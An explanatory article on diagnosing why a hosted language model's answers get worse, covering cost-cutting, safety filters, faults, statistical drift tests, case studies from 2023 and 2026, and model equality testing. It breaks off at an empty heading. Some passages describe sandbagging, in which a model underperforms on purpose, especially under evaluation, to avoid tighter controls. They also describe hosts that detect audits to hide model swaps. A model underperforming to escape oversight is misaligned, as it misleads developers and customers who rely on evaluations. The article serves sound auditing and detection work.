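# Telling a model's limits from deliberate underperformance in a service seen only from outside

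## How a model service works and why its answers may be poor

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, using billions of numbers, called weights, that were adjusted during training. Most people who use the strongest models never have a copy of one. They send a request to a provider, from a chat window or from their own software through an application programming interface (API), and the provider's machines send back an answer. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe how the customer pays for a named model and sees the requests and answers, but cannot inspect what ran in between.

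When the answers get worse, the customer has to infer the cause. Suppose a small software firm uses a coding assistant built on a hosted model. Every night the firm gives the assistant the same 200 broken programs to repair and runs automatic tests on the repairs. About 160 repairs passed each night in September, but only about 130 passed in November. The model's name is the same as before, and nobody at the firm remembers changing anything.

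### One request, stage by stage

The *served system* is everything that produces an answer: the weights, the numerical precision at which they run, the filters, the router, the instructions and settings, and the surrounding software. The model name on the invoice usually refers only to the weights.

The firm's request carries a key that identifies its account, so the provider can treat it differently from another customer's. OpenAI, for example, runs an approval programme for security work called Daybreak. An ordinary account that requests GPT-6.2 Astra gets standard safeguards. An account approved for Daybreak's higher tier gets fewer refusals from the same model if Daybreak is switched on for that request. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an account's approved access also affects which model it gets through an alias (a name that the provider can point at different models over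 time).

The request is next checked by safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for restricted subjects. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists cyber harm, biology and help with building competing AI models among a classifier's grounds for declining a request, and warns that harmless work in all three fields can trigger it. Anthropic explains that on Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 the checks cover files, memory and web search results as well as what the user types. If one of the firm's 200 programs contains a sample exploit, the classifier may flag that file even if nobody has opened it in years. Anthropic keeps refining these classifiers without renaming the models. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that an extra check can delay an answer, so a slow reply is poor evidence of long reasoning.

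A router may then pick the model that answers. *Rerouting* means answering with a different model from the one the user selected, and providers do it for different reasons. When a biology classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic passes the request to Opus 5, which has less biological capability. ChatGPT reroutes over usage limits. A subscriber on the $200 plan who uses up the week's GPT-6 Pro allowance gets GPT-5.6 at medium thinking, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. A router's choices can also change over time. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described a router that chose between a fast model and a reasoning model for each message, and that OpenAI continuously retrained on signals such as users switching models. On the Plus and Pro plans, the fastest mode no longer moves hard requests up to more thinking, though OpenAI says ChatGPT can still switch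 for safety. A user's workplace administrator can also cause rerouting, because OpenAI has given business administrators a setting that sends automatic reasoning requests to a smaller model. Providers can also change the model behind an alias. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company updated the model behind "chat-latest" on 7 October 2026 and again on 24 November.

The provider can put its own instructions, called the *system prompt*, in front of the firm's text, along with formatting templates. *AgentProv* (2026) points out that these additions shift the wording of answers while the weights stay the same, enough that some text-based audits wrongly flag honest providers for swapping models. If the provider adds a line telling the model to keep its edits small, the firm might get several fewer repairs.

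The *effort setting* controls how much the model reasons before it answers. On Claude models it has five levels, from low to max. Anthropic's *Effort* says that it governs tool calls as well as text, so a coding assistant at a lower level tends to open fewer files and run fewer checks. A request that leaves the setting out runs at high on Claude Opus 5 but at medium on Claude Opus 5.5, so a customer who upgrades can get less effort. A level also doesn't correspond to the same amount of computation on every model, since Anthropic calibrated the levels differently for Claude Sonnet 5.5 than for Sonnet 5. Providers can also change the setting without the customer seeing it, as OpenAI did when it briefly lowered reasoning effort in a test in July 2026. Android Authority reported both the test and its reversal.

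The model then runs. The provider may store its weights at lower precision (*quantization*), which saves memory and computation but slightly alters the answers. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) ranks undisclosed quantization as the mildest of the things a host might do. It ranks serving another model under the requested name as worse, and detecting likely audits and sending only those to the genuine model as worse still. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says that the company does not update the weights or configuration behind a model ID. It adds that the router, classifiers and sampling logic can change, and that such an update is the most likely cause of an unexpected shift in behaviour. A customer with only API access has to take both statements on trust.

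For each next token the model computes a score zᵢ for every token in its vocabulary. The sampler turns the scores into probabilities and draws one, usually by the rule

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature. At a low T the likeliest token wins nearly every time, and at a high T the draw spreads out. A provider can change T, or exclude unlikely tokens, without touching the weights, and customers of GPT-6 Astra cannot set T themselves. Because the draw is random, the same broken program gets different repairs on different nights, and a handful of lost repairs means little.

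The text comes back with metadata that includes a model name, token counts and the reason the answer stopped. The firm should save all of it. A refusal from Anthropic's API arrives as an ordinary successful response, often with no text in it, and test software that checks only for error codes will count it as a failed repair. The metadata also show which model answered and whether a fallback ran. But the provider supplies this information itself. A dishonest host can forge the model name, and *IMMACULATE* (2026) notes that misreported token counts leave no observable sign in the output.

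### Capability and performance

A model's *capability* on a task is the best it can do under good conditions, and its *performance* is what it does on a given occasion. S(t, c) is the model's average score on task t under conditions c, which include the prompt, the effort setting, the tools and the number of attempts. Capability on t is the highest value of S(t, c) over all workable conditions, so the average score under any one set of those conditions cannot exceed it.

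A repeatable success shows that the model can do the task, but even a hundred failures show only that it fails under the conditions tested. A *capability limit* is a failure that remains under the best conditions anyone has found, and it is always provisional because someone may find better ones. Anthropic sensibly advises customers of Claude Fable 5.2 to reserve max effort mainly for measuring the model's ceiling, but effort is one condition among several, and a missing tool can lower the score at any effort level.

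The firm can treat the 160 repairs in September as good evidence of the ability of whatever model was answering that month. If the same weights are answering now, the ability is still there and something is keeping it from showing. If different weights are answering, the September score is a poor guide to what they can do.

### Five explanations, and whose intention each involves

The model may give poor answers because it is unable to do better, which nobody intends. Such a limit can explain a drop in performance on 200 unchanged programs only if a weaker model has replaced the original.

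The provider, the company that built the coding assistant, or the firm's own administrator may have reduced the computation spent on an answer by lowering the effort setting, switching to a smaller model, or storing the weights at lower precision. The aim is to save money or time, or to spread load. Cai and colleagues give both profit and load balancing as motives for substituting models. Whoever made the change accepts the worse answers or fails to notice them, and the model is not deliberately underperforming.

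Under a *policy restriction*, the provider deliberately gives less help on certain topics or to certain users. These restrictions are usually meant to prevent misuse, but they can also protect the provider's commercial interests, as with Anthropic's category for work on competing models. A restriction is *silent* if the user is not told when it applies. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Anthropic had silent restrictions on Claude Fable 5 until June 2026, when it made them visible.

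A *fault* is an unintended defect. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault that had degraded image understanding in two GPT-6 models. Customers easily mistake faults for cost-cutting. Anthropic blamed infrastructure bugs for weeks of poor answers and denied ever lowering quality because of demand (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The remaining explanation is *sandbagging*, in which a model hides its true capabilities, either because someone trained it to or for its own ends. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) addresses the case where a model underperforms on safety evaluations and so appears less dangerous than it is. A model need not be conscious to underperform intentionally in this sense, as long as its failure depends on what failing would achieve. For example, it might complete a task when the result has no consequences but fail the same task when success would bring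 tighter controls.

A provider and its model can have different intentions. If the provider quietly sends the firm's requests to a cheaper model, it means to deliver less, while the cheaper model performs as well as it can. If a model sandbags on its own, its developer may want full performance, test for it, and be as misled as the customer. The provider's and model's intentions can also match, as they would if a developer trained a model to fail a regulator's test.

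Finding the mechanism behind poor answers does not establish the reason for it. If the firm proves that a smaller model has been answering, the reason could be to save money, a safety policy, or a bug in the router.

### Three questions inside one complaint

When the firm's engineers say that the provider has dumbed the model down, they are making three claims that need different evidence: that the served system changed, that the model could do better, and that somebody meant it to do worse.

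Whether the system changed is a matter of comparison. Cai and colleagues state a version of it as a hypothesis test. Let P_actual(y|x) be the probability that the service returns answer y to request x, and P_spec(y|x) the same probability for the advertised model. An honest provider satisfies

P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x) for every request x that the tester might send.

To test for change over time, the firm would replace P_spec with September's probabilities. Enough evidence against the equation would then show that the probabilities differ from September's, but not that the answers got worse, because fixing a bug would make the equation false just as introducing one would.

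To show that the model could do better, someone has to find conditions that reliably give better results. The model need not have changed, since an assistant that has run at low effort since its first day could always have done better. Whether anyone meant it to do worse depends on decisions, and two systems with identical outputs can differ on this. If a fault in November caused the firm to lose its 30 repairs, the engineers are right about the change and the unused ability but wrong about the motive.

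### What each explanation predicts

An outside tester cannot inspect the inside of the served system but can vary the request. The table shows what to expect when the tester changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. These are tendencies, and individual cases may not follow them.

| Explanation | Topic | Account | Time of day | Effort setting | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limit | Failures follow difficulty, whatever the subject | No difference | No difference | More effort helps up to a ceiling | Small gains that soon run out |
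| Reduced effort | Long, many-step tasks suffer most, in any subject | Differs by plan, or after a usage limit | Differs if the cut follows load; otherwise a single step down | Raising it restores quality, unless the cut lies in a smaller model or coarser weights | Asking for more care helps a little or not at all |
| Policy restriction | Failures cluster in restricted subjects, even on easy tasks | Differs by approval or trust | No daily cycle; a step when the policy changes | Little effect | Removing a trigger word or file can restore the answer |
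| Fault | Failures follow a technical feature, such as images or long inputs | Differs if accounts reach different servers | Starts on a date, may come and go, ends with a repair | Little or erratic effect | Little effect, unless it avoids the broken part |
| Sandbagging | Failures cluster in abilities that the model gains by hiding | No difference, unless the prompt reveals who is asking | No difference, unless the prompt contains a telling date | May not help, and could make the concealment better | Changes with hints of a test or its stakes, though the task is the same |

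Several causes have similar entries in the table. Policy restrictions and sandbagging both produce failures on dangerous subjects, and both can respond to wording. The account column helps to distinguish them, because the provider's software checks approvals that the model may never receive as input. Load-dependent cuts and intermittent faults can both vary by the hour. OpenAI has said that free users' limits on GPT-5.5 may vary with system conditions, so a daily pattern in a free account may reflect only an announced limit. A host that recognises audits can remove the differences in every row by giving the tester good answers throughout.

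The firm can still learn a lot from a few hours of testing. If the 30 lost repairs are the long ones and the model completes them again at high effort, the likely cause is a lowered effort setting. If they all involve security code and succeed from an account with special approval, a filter is more likely. Sandbagging would be surprising in routine repairs. To take it seriously, the firm would want to rule out filters and see something like the model fixing a bug when the prompt describes an ordinary job, but failing on the same bug when the prompt mentions an evaluation of its skills.

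### Levels of access

A tester can do everything described so far with text alone, but slowly. Some services also return token probabilities, usually as logarithms ("logprobs"), which make small changes far easier to detect. Suppose the probability of a certain first token falls from 0.62 to 0.58. A tester who sees only text needs roughly 2,300 answers from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5 per cent false-alarm rate. A tester who sees probabilities can measure the fall with a few requests, apart from some numerical noise. Cai and colleagues found in March 2025 that four of eleven providers, including Anthropic, returned no probabilities, while OpenAI returned them for the top 20 tokens. OpenAI has since withheld them on GPT-6 Astra.

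Fine-tuning access lets a customer train the model further through the provider's service, to try to elicit an ability that prompts have not. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new training jobs from existing customers after 6 January 2027.

A tester who has the weights can do much more, including running the model without a filter or router, training it freely, and examining its internal computation as it answers. But the weights don't show which system handled the firm's requests in November. Finding that out requires internal records, which include deployment logs, routing decisions, filter rules, and the messages in which staff settled on them. These records are also the most direct evidence of what the provider's staff intended. If the model was hiding something, though, the records may not help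 explain what it was doing, because its developer may not know either.

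## Establishing whether quality has fallen

The firm should confirm that its assistant got worse before asking why. That takes a fixed set of tasks, results on those tasks from when the service was good, and enough runs to tell a real decline from bad luck. The firm already has its September results. Many customers have no such earlier results, and they can collect them later only if the provider still offers the old version.

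### Freezing the test

The tasks should be private, because a later model may have been trained on public ones, and then its score can stay up while its other work gets worse. They should also resemble the firm's real work, including the way its staff use the assistant. Tasks that the model always failed in September cannot reveal a fall, so the set should include many that it usually passed.

Besides the metadata returned with each answer, the firm should log the time, the account, the model requested, the effort setting, the full prompt, and the version of every piece of software involved. Versions matter because coding assistants change quickly. Anthropic's release notes for its coding agent, Claude Code, list new versions on both 17 and 18 April 2026. The firm should also keep the assistant's own logs. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Claude Code rerouted a flagged Claude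 Fable 5 request to an older model, it recorded the switch only in a separate log event, which evaluators had to search for.

Then the firm should look for a cause on its own side. It can reinstall September's version of the assistant, restore September's instruction files, and run the 200 programs again. If about 160 repairs pass, the cause is probably a change on the firm's machines. It should also rerun its automatic tests on the repairs it saved in September. Those repairs haven't changed, so if fewer of them pass now, the tests have become harder to pass, perhaps because a library is out of date or the time limit is too short for a busier machine.

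When a firm uses an AI model to grade answers, the grader can change as well. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) keeps a fixed set of human-graded answers and has the current AI grader rescore them at regular intervals. Because the answers and human grades stay the same, only a change in the grader can change the gap between its scores and the human grades. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the grader, the method correctly identified the grader as the source of the change in all 60 runs.

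### How much is luck

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the noise in a score into two parts, one from the choice of tasks and one from the randomness of the answers:

variance of the average score = (Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n

Here n is the number of tasks, x is a task's long-run pass rate, and σ² is the variance of single results around that rate. At a pass rate of 80 per cent, the two parts add up to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A 200-task score then has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of √(0.16/200), or 2.8 percentage points.

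That figure is right for a claim about broken programs in general. But the firm's nightly test repeats the same 200 programs, so only the randomness of the answers varies from night to night. Suppose a tenth of the programs switch between pass and fail from one night to the next when nothing has changed. E[σ²] is then 0.05, and the nightly total typically differs from 160 by about three repairs. A total of 130 is far outside that range. A single bad night could still come from an outage that affected all 200 runs, so the firm should use several nights from each period.

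The firm can measure the switching rate instead of guessing it. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, starts with a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model and should find no difference. The firm could compare the first half of September with the second. Kaplan also makes changes of known strength to check that the test responds to them. The firm could do this by running the model at a lower effort setting for one night.

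Repeating each task reduces the randomness in the results. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten cuts the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repeats add little because they don't reduce the variation between questions. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers. Lowering it changes the model's behaviour and can turn randomness that repeats would have averaged out into differences between questions, which repeats can't average out.

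Related tasks also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. One mathematics benchmark has 250 questions, each in ten languages, and Miller found that its standard error was 1.9 times as large once he allowed for the repetition. On a reading benchmark with many questions per passage, it was three times as large. If 50 of the firm's 200 programs come from one codebase, they may well fail together.

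### Comparing two periods

An unpaired comparison uses only the two pass rates. A paired comparison counts the tasks whose results changed between the two periods. Pairing removes much of the noise from differences in task difficulty, and it requires no extra testing if the same tasks were used in both periods.

The number of tasks needed in each period is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × V / δ²

where δ is the fall that the firm wants to detect and V is the variance of the difference on a single task. The values z₁ and z₂ set the error rates. For a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and a *statistical power* (the probability of detecting a fall that is really there) of 80 per cent, they are 1.96 and 0.84, and their squared sum is about 7.85.

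Detecting a fall in the pass rate from 80 to 77 per cent takes about 2,900 tasks per period in an unpaired comparison, because V is 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.337 and n = 7.85 × 0.337 / 0.03². In a paired comparison, V depends on how many tasks change outcome. If 10 per cent do, then 6.5 per cent went from pass to fail and 3.5 per cent went from fail to pass. V is then 0.10 − 0.03² = 0.099, and the firm needs about 860 tasks. Detecting a fall from 80 to 70 per cent takes only about 290 tasks per period, even without pairing.

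If the firm runs its 200 programs once in each period, an unpaired comparison has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of about 12 points. A paired comparison has the same chance of detecting a fall of about 6 points if a tenth of the programs change outcome. The actual fall was 15 points. Suppose that 37 programs went from pass to fail and 7 from fail to pass. The net loss of 30 is then 30/√44 = 4.5 standard errors in a paired comparison and 3.4 in an unpaired one, and either result is strong evidence of a fall.

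A finding of "no significant change" does not rule out a fall in quality. If 20 of the 200 programs change outcome in a paired run but the net difference is zero, the 95 per cent interval still runs from a fall of 4.4 percentage points to a gain of 4.4. Kaplan recommends always stating how large a change the test could have missed.

The statistical methods are well established, and free software implements them. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for paired tests and corrections for multiple comparisons. Its re-analysis of a public comparison of several models found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. Running the tasks can also be inexpensive. On the public coding tasks of AI Stupid Level, a site that tracks model quality, GPT-6.2 Astra cost $24.40 per thousand correct answers and passed 95 per cent of the time. At that price,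 running 2,900 tasks in each of two periods would cost about $135, though long agent tasks can cost far more.

### Checking every night

The firm gets new results every night and will be tempted to test for a fall every morning. A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, run independently on 30 mornings, has a 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm. Li tried what he describes as the usual industry practice of rerunning a test on a rolling window whenever a new result arrives. It raised an alarm on 75 per cent of the streams in which nothing had changed.

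The simplest correction, called Bonferroni, divides the error rate by the number of checks. With 30 checks, each one uses a rate of 0.17 per cent. The threshold rises from 1.96 standard errors to 3.14, and the number of tasks needed for 80 per cent power roughly doubles. The firm needs the same correction if it checks many kinds of task separately, but checking them separately is still worthwhile. In Li's experiments, a monitor that followed each topic detected a mild decline confined to one of them, while a monitor that pooled all topics never did.

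Li's own method allows any number of checks. It works like a series of fair bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose that the September pass rate was exactly 80 per cent and that the firm draws programs from its set at random. The firm starts with a stake of 1, which it multiplies by 0.8 after each pass and by 1.8 after each failure. While the pass rate stays at 80 per cent, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.8 = 1, so the firm can't expect to gain. By Ville's theorem, the stake then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The firm can therefore check after every result and raise the alarm at 20, with at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm however long the test runs.

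If the pass rate drops to 65 per cent, the stake grows by about 6 per cent per task and reaches 20 after roughly 50 tasks. If it drops only to 77 per cent, the same bets are too large and the stake would tend to shrink. Even with the best bets for that smaller drop, the alarm takes about 1,100 tasks. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general problem as limiting false alarms while detecting changes quickly.

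### The GPT-4 dispute of 2023

A large and careful sample doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. In 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 had got worse since its release, and *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm it. The paper compared the versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI had frozen in March and June on the same questions. Asked whether a number was prime and told to think step by step, the March version was right 84.0 per cent of the time and the June version 51.1 per cent. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. GPT-3.5 improved on the same questions, from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent.

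The dispute was over what had fallen, since chance could not explain a 33-point drop on 1,000 questions. Kaplan notes that when Chen and colleagues asked the same version the same questions twice, its answers differed only 2.8 or 7.0 per cent of the time.

In the first version of the study, every number was prime, so the right answer was always yes. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested both versions of the model on 500 composite numbers in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite", so neither could really do the task. Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites of their own, and the March version still scored 84.0 per cent on the mixed set.

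The two results are compatible because the studies used different composite numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95 per cent of which have such a factor. A model that works through the steps can immediately rule out an even number or a multiple of five as prime. The March version did this, but the June version mostly skipped the steps and answered "No". Without the instruction to think step by step, even the March version scored only 59.6 per cent.

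The code test had a similar flaw. Chen and colleagues checked whether the model's output would run unedited. The June version tended to add text around its code, so its output failed even when the code was correct.

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but that nothing in the study showed a loss of capability. They argued that a model acquires its abilities in an expensive first stage of training that the developer doesn't repeat, while cheaper later training often changes which abilities it displays. They were right that the study didn't show a loss of capability, but they did not show that the June version could still match March's results. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American that it was very hard to say whether the models were getting better or worse in general. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that a model's retained ability is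 little comfort to a customer whose software has stopped working.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The complaints about Claude Code in early 2026 followed a similar course, but this time the provider found real faults. Users cancelled subscriptions and, as Fortune (2026) reported, said they felt "gaslit" by the company's replies. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the faults to three changes.

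| Change | In effect | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, for users who kept the default |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, in sessions left idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to be brief | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the effort setting because the model sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program seemed frozen. Users saw a dialog box about the change, and most of them stayed on medium. Nobody would see that dialog box during an unattended nightly run like the firm's.

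The bug came from an attempt to make old sessions quicker to resume. If a user came back after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once. Instead, it deleted older reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and use tools oddly. Anthropic thinks the bug also used up customers' usage limits faster.

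The instruction to be brief set a limit of 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy.

The lowered effort and the bug overlapped from 26 March to 7 April, and none of the three changes was active from 11 to 15 April. Two customers could therefore have had quite different experiences, and one who tested on 13 April would have found no problems caused by these changes. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first had difficulty distinguishing the reports from normal variation in user feedback.

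Anthropic's internal tests failed in a different way each time. They showed that medium effort gave slightly worse results, but Anthropic judged the loss worth the time saved, a trade-off it later called wrong. The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software test, and everyday use by staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and many staff weren't using the public version of the program. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find, one by suppressing it in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week. Weeks of testing the instruction to be brief showed no harm because the tests were too narrow. When Anthropic later removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

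A frozen test like the firm's would have caught only some of these faults. It could have detected the lower effort if the firm had left the setting at its default. It would have missed the bug, because each nightly repair starts a new session and finishes within the hour. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, estimated that he spends more time in sessions he has left idle than in new ones, and he had 11 idle sessions open as he wrote. A test set for someone like him needs tasks with a long pause in the middle. A customer who tested the models directly through the API would have seen none of the three faults, since according to Anthropic they never affected the API.

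The effect of the instruction to be brief is harder to detect. If scores dropped 3 percentage points from a base of 80%, the firm would have needed about 860 paired results, and four nights of its test give 800. That is nearly enough for a claim about its own 200 programs, provided that the instruction lowered scores on them as much as on the one evaluation that showed the drop.

### What one engineer's logs could establish

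Three weeks before the postmortem, Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, published a much longer case against Claude Code in a GitHub issue. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* dates the issue to 2 April and gives its title as "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates". The issue reports an analysis of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. The same figures appear in Ben Vanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote from Vanik's logs.

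The assistant read 6.6 files per edit from 30 January to 12 February, and 2.0 from 8 to 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6 to 34 per cent. The report also estimated that the model's typical block of reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 by the end of the month. It inferred that Anthropic had cut the model's reasoning and hidden it from users at the same time, and that the amount of reasoning now depended on how busy the service was.

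The postmortem confirmed the central complaint for March and identified a lower effort setting as one cause. But the decline in the logs starts in mid-February, before any of the three changes. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, suggested on Hacker News that another cause was adaptive thinking, the default since 9 February, in which Opus 4.6 adjusts how long it thinks. He later added that in some sessions sent at high effort, adaptive thinking had given certain turns no reasoning. The postmortem doesn't list it as a cause. The date fits the logs well, but a change of model is a simpler explanation that also fits. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, so at least the first days of the "good" period ran on an older model.

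The evidence for the inference about hidden reasoning is weaker. Cherny said that hiding the reasoning changed only what users could see. The logs can't be used to check this, because Anthropic lowered the default effort on 4 March, one day before the first hidden blocks appear. The report's estimates also show that reasoning was already declining before any of it was hidden.

The postmortem does not mention rationing by load, and Vanik's report contains only weak evidence for it. In that report, the typical amount of reasoning at the highest hour of the day was 2.6 times that at the lowest before the reasoning was hidden, and 8.8 times afterwards. The later figure depends on one hour with only 13 blocks. Without that hour and another with 50, the ratio is again 2.6.

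Vanik's way of working changed too. He ran one to three sessions at a time in February and five to ten or more, across ten projects, in March. His requests rose from about 1,500 to 119,000. Reads per edit had already dropped from 21.8 to 6.3 between the first two weeks in the logs, when he was still happy with the service, so the measure seems to vary a lot with the kind of work. According to the report, a script also detected the model making excuses or trying to stop early 173 times after 8 March and never before. But Vanik wrote the script in response to such incidents, so the earlier zero is hard to interpret.

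Vanik's logs were good evidence that his results had got worse, and they gave Anthropic a reason to investigate. To find out why, he would have needed to run the same tasks again, changing one setting at a time. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* gave both sides too much credit when it judged that the reported symptoms closely matched Anthropic's three causes. The logs end on 1 April, so they cover less than a week of the bug and none of the period when the instruction to be brief was in place.

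### Public trackers

A customer without its own baseline might turn to a public tracker, but most of these have small samples. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes one that runs 50 tasks a day from SWE-Bench-Pro, a public set of software problems, through Claude Code itself. By the tracker's own figures, a change must reach 13.8 points to be significant on one day's results, 4.8 on a week's and 2.3 on a month's. A real fall of that size would reach the threshold only about half the time. To be detected 80 per cent of the time, a fall must be about 20 points over a day, 7 over a week or 3.3 over a month. The tracker could plausibly have detected a month of lower effort, but not a 3-point drop that lasted four days.

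Dylan Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* plots daily results from the same benchmark with 90 per cent intervals. Over 95 days, about nine or ten of those intervals should miss the true rate even if that rate never changes. A reader who picks out the worst days will therefore find apparent declines in a stable service.

AI Stupid Level is more ambitious, with 28 models and more than 203,000 runs since August 2025 by its own account, and it was still publishing results in December 2026. Its *AI drift detection* describes coding tests every four hours and a quick hourly check for sharp drops. Each coding run seems to contain only seven tasks, judging by its example of a model that attempted "5/7 tasks". That makes about 42 attempts per model per day, or 294 a week. But the attempts are always at the same handful of problems, so a fault that doesn't affect them won't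 show up however often the site repeats the tests.

AI Stupid Level checks for lasting declines with a standard change detector called Page–Hinkley. Li tested a carefully calibrated detector of this type on a small but real change in an AI grader. It kept false alarms within its limit but caught the change only 8 per cent of the time. The site leaves refused tasks out of a model's score, on the grounds that a refusal does not measure ability. This is reasonable for comparing models, but a customer who relies on the score alone could miss a new policy restriction.

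Some public claims of decline compare scores from different sets of tasks. In April 2026, the benchmark team BridgeBench announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed", citing a drop in accuracy from 83.3 to 68.3 per cent. According to Blockport's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 'Nerfed' Criticized*, the computer scientist Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first score came from 6 tasks and the second from 30. The score on the six tasks common to both runs had barely changed.

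## Comparing the service with a trusted copy of the model

A falling score shows that something has changed, but not whether the service still runs the advertised model. The firm can test this directly if its assistant runs on a model with open weights, which the developer has published for anyone to download. Many companies host the same open models and compete on price, which gives them a reason to save money by lowering quality. The firm can download the weights, run them on a rented machine, and compare this *reference copy* with the service.

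A tester can't simply check whether the service and the trusted copy give identical answers. Cai and colleagues tried this with Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, always picking the most likely token to remove chance. On 100 prompts, the answers from hosted services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies. Rounding differs slightly between machines and software, and even on the same machine under different loads. These small differences can change a token, which can alter everything that follows it.

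The tester therefore collects answers from both and compares how often each source gives each answer, which statisticians call a two-sample problem. The claim to be tested, H₀, is the earlier condition for an honest provider, limited to the prompts in the test. With P for the copy's probabilities and Q for the service's, it is

H₀: P(y|x) = Q(y|x) for every prompt x in the test

### Model Equality Testing

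*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turned this into a test that a customer can afford. The tester chooses about 25 prompts and runs them on both the service and the copy, ten times on each, with the same settings. For each prompt in the main experiments, the researchers gave the model 100 characters from a Wikipedia article in one of five languages and asked it to continue for up to 50 tokens.

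The tester then needs a measure of how alike two answers are, known as a kernel. The one that worked best is crude. It is zero for answers to different prompts. For two answers to the same prompt, it lines them up and counts the positions where they have the same token:

k(y, y′) = Σᵢ 1{yᵢ = y′ᵢ}

If every word is a token, "the cat sat down" and "the dog sat down" score 3 because they have the same token in three positions. Gao and colleagues also tried a kernel that compares every shared run of tokens. In principle, it can detect any difference, but the simpler count of matching positions needed fewer samples.

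The next step combines these scores into the Maximum Mean Discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two answers from the copy, q and q′ are two from the service, and E means the average over all such pairs. The first two terms measure how similar answers from the same source are, and the third measures how similar the copy's answers are to the service's. If both sources have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. If the service runs something else, answers from different sources are less similar on average than answers from the same source, and the MMD is positive.

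An MMD estimated from a few hundred answers will almost never be exactly zero, so the tester needs a threshold. One way to set it is to shuffle the labels "copy" and "service" among the answers, recompute the MMD, and repeat perhaps 1,000 times. Under H₀ the labels are arbitrary, so the original value should look like the shuffled ones. If it is larger than 95 per cent of them, the tester rejects H₀, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

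With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against versions of a model that ran at lower precision or carried a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, but this matters little because customers generally accept 16-bit. It detected every swap between unrelated models, but only about three in four swaps between two Llama models.

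Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024, where an endpoint is one company's service for one model. The endpoints covered nine companies and four of Meta's Llama models. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both a 32-bit and a 16-bit copy of the model. Eleven failed, including all of Perplexity's. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. However, its answers also seemed less varied than the copy's, which a change in sampling settings could cause without any change of model. Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that would alter the answers, and one of them, Together.ai, passed every test. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang co-founded Together.ai and state that no provider saw the results before publication.

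Auditing an endpoint cost no more than a dollar with any of the three prompt sets. But failing the test is a poor measure of harm, because on a set of coding problems, the distance between two endpoints was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy (R² = 0.39).

### The rank-based uniformity test

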